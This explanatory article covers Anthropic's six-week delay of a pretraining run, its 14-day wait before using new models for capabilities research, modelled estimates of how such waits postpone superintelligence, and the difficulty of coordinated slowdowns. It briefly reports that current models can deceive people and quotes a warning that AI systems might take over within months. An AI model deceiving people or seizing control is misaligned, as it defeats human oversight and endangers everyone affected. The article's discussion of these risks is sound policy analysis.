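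Extra time helps only if researchers can use it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying alignment with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act coherently and deceive people, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. If so, much alignment work is serial because it has to wait until capable models exist, and a year of delay is worth more now than it would have been in 2023.

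On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, no incident prompted the delay, and the company wanted to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI.

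Lifland reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, delaying one model by six weeks delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic stopped only that one training run and continued its other research. The alignment team still gets six weeks with the model's predecessors before the new one begins training, so the delay may help with the next model more than with superintelligence.

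Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. These delays accumulate because each wait slows another round of AI helping to build better AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is not longer because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Anthropic's rule exempts alignment and security work, so alignment researchers could use each new model two weeks before their colleagues in capabilities.

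Lifland gives similar figures for the waits, but both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent support. The model's results depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. Still, the measures would gain the year or two that Amodei wants only if the estimates were far too low. The AI Futures Project wants much more time, and in July it called for governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in November that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

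Outsiders can't easily check a voluntary delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that the schedule probably did change, because the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The stated reason was to protect the model from theft. Better security may justify a six-week delay, but it does not show how to align a superintelligence.

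The stakes also give companies and countries a reason to keep going. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, yet fear losing to a rival that does not. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing AI development across the industry. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says the tools for doing so do not exist and that competition discourages any company or country from acting alone. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down.

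How long one country could wait depends on its lead. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, the United States could delay for up to a year without falling behind. But Lifland thinks alignment needs many years, and a delay that long would probably require an agreement with China.
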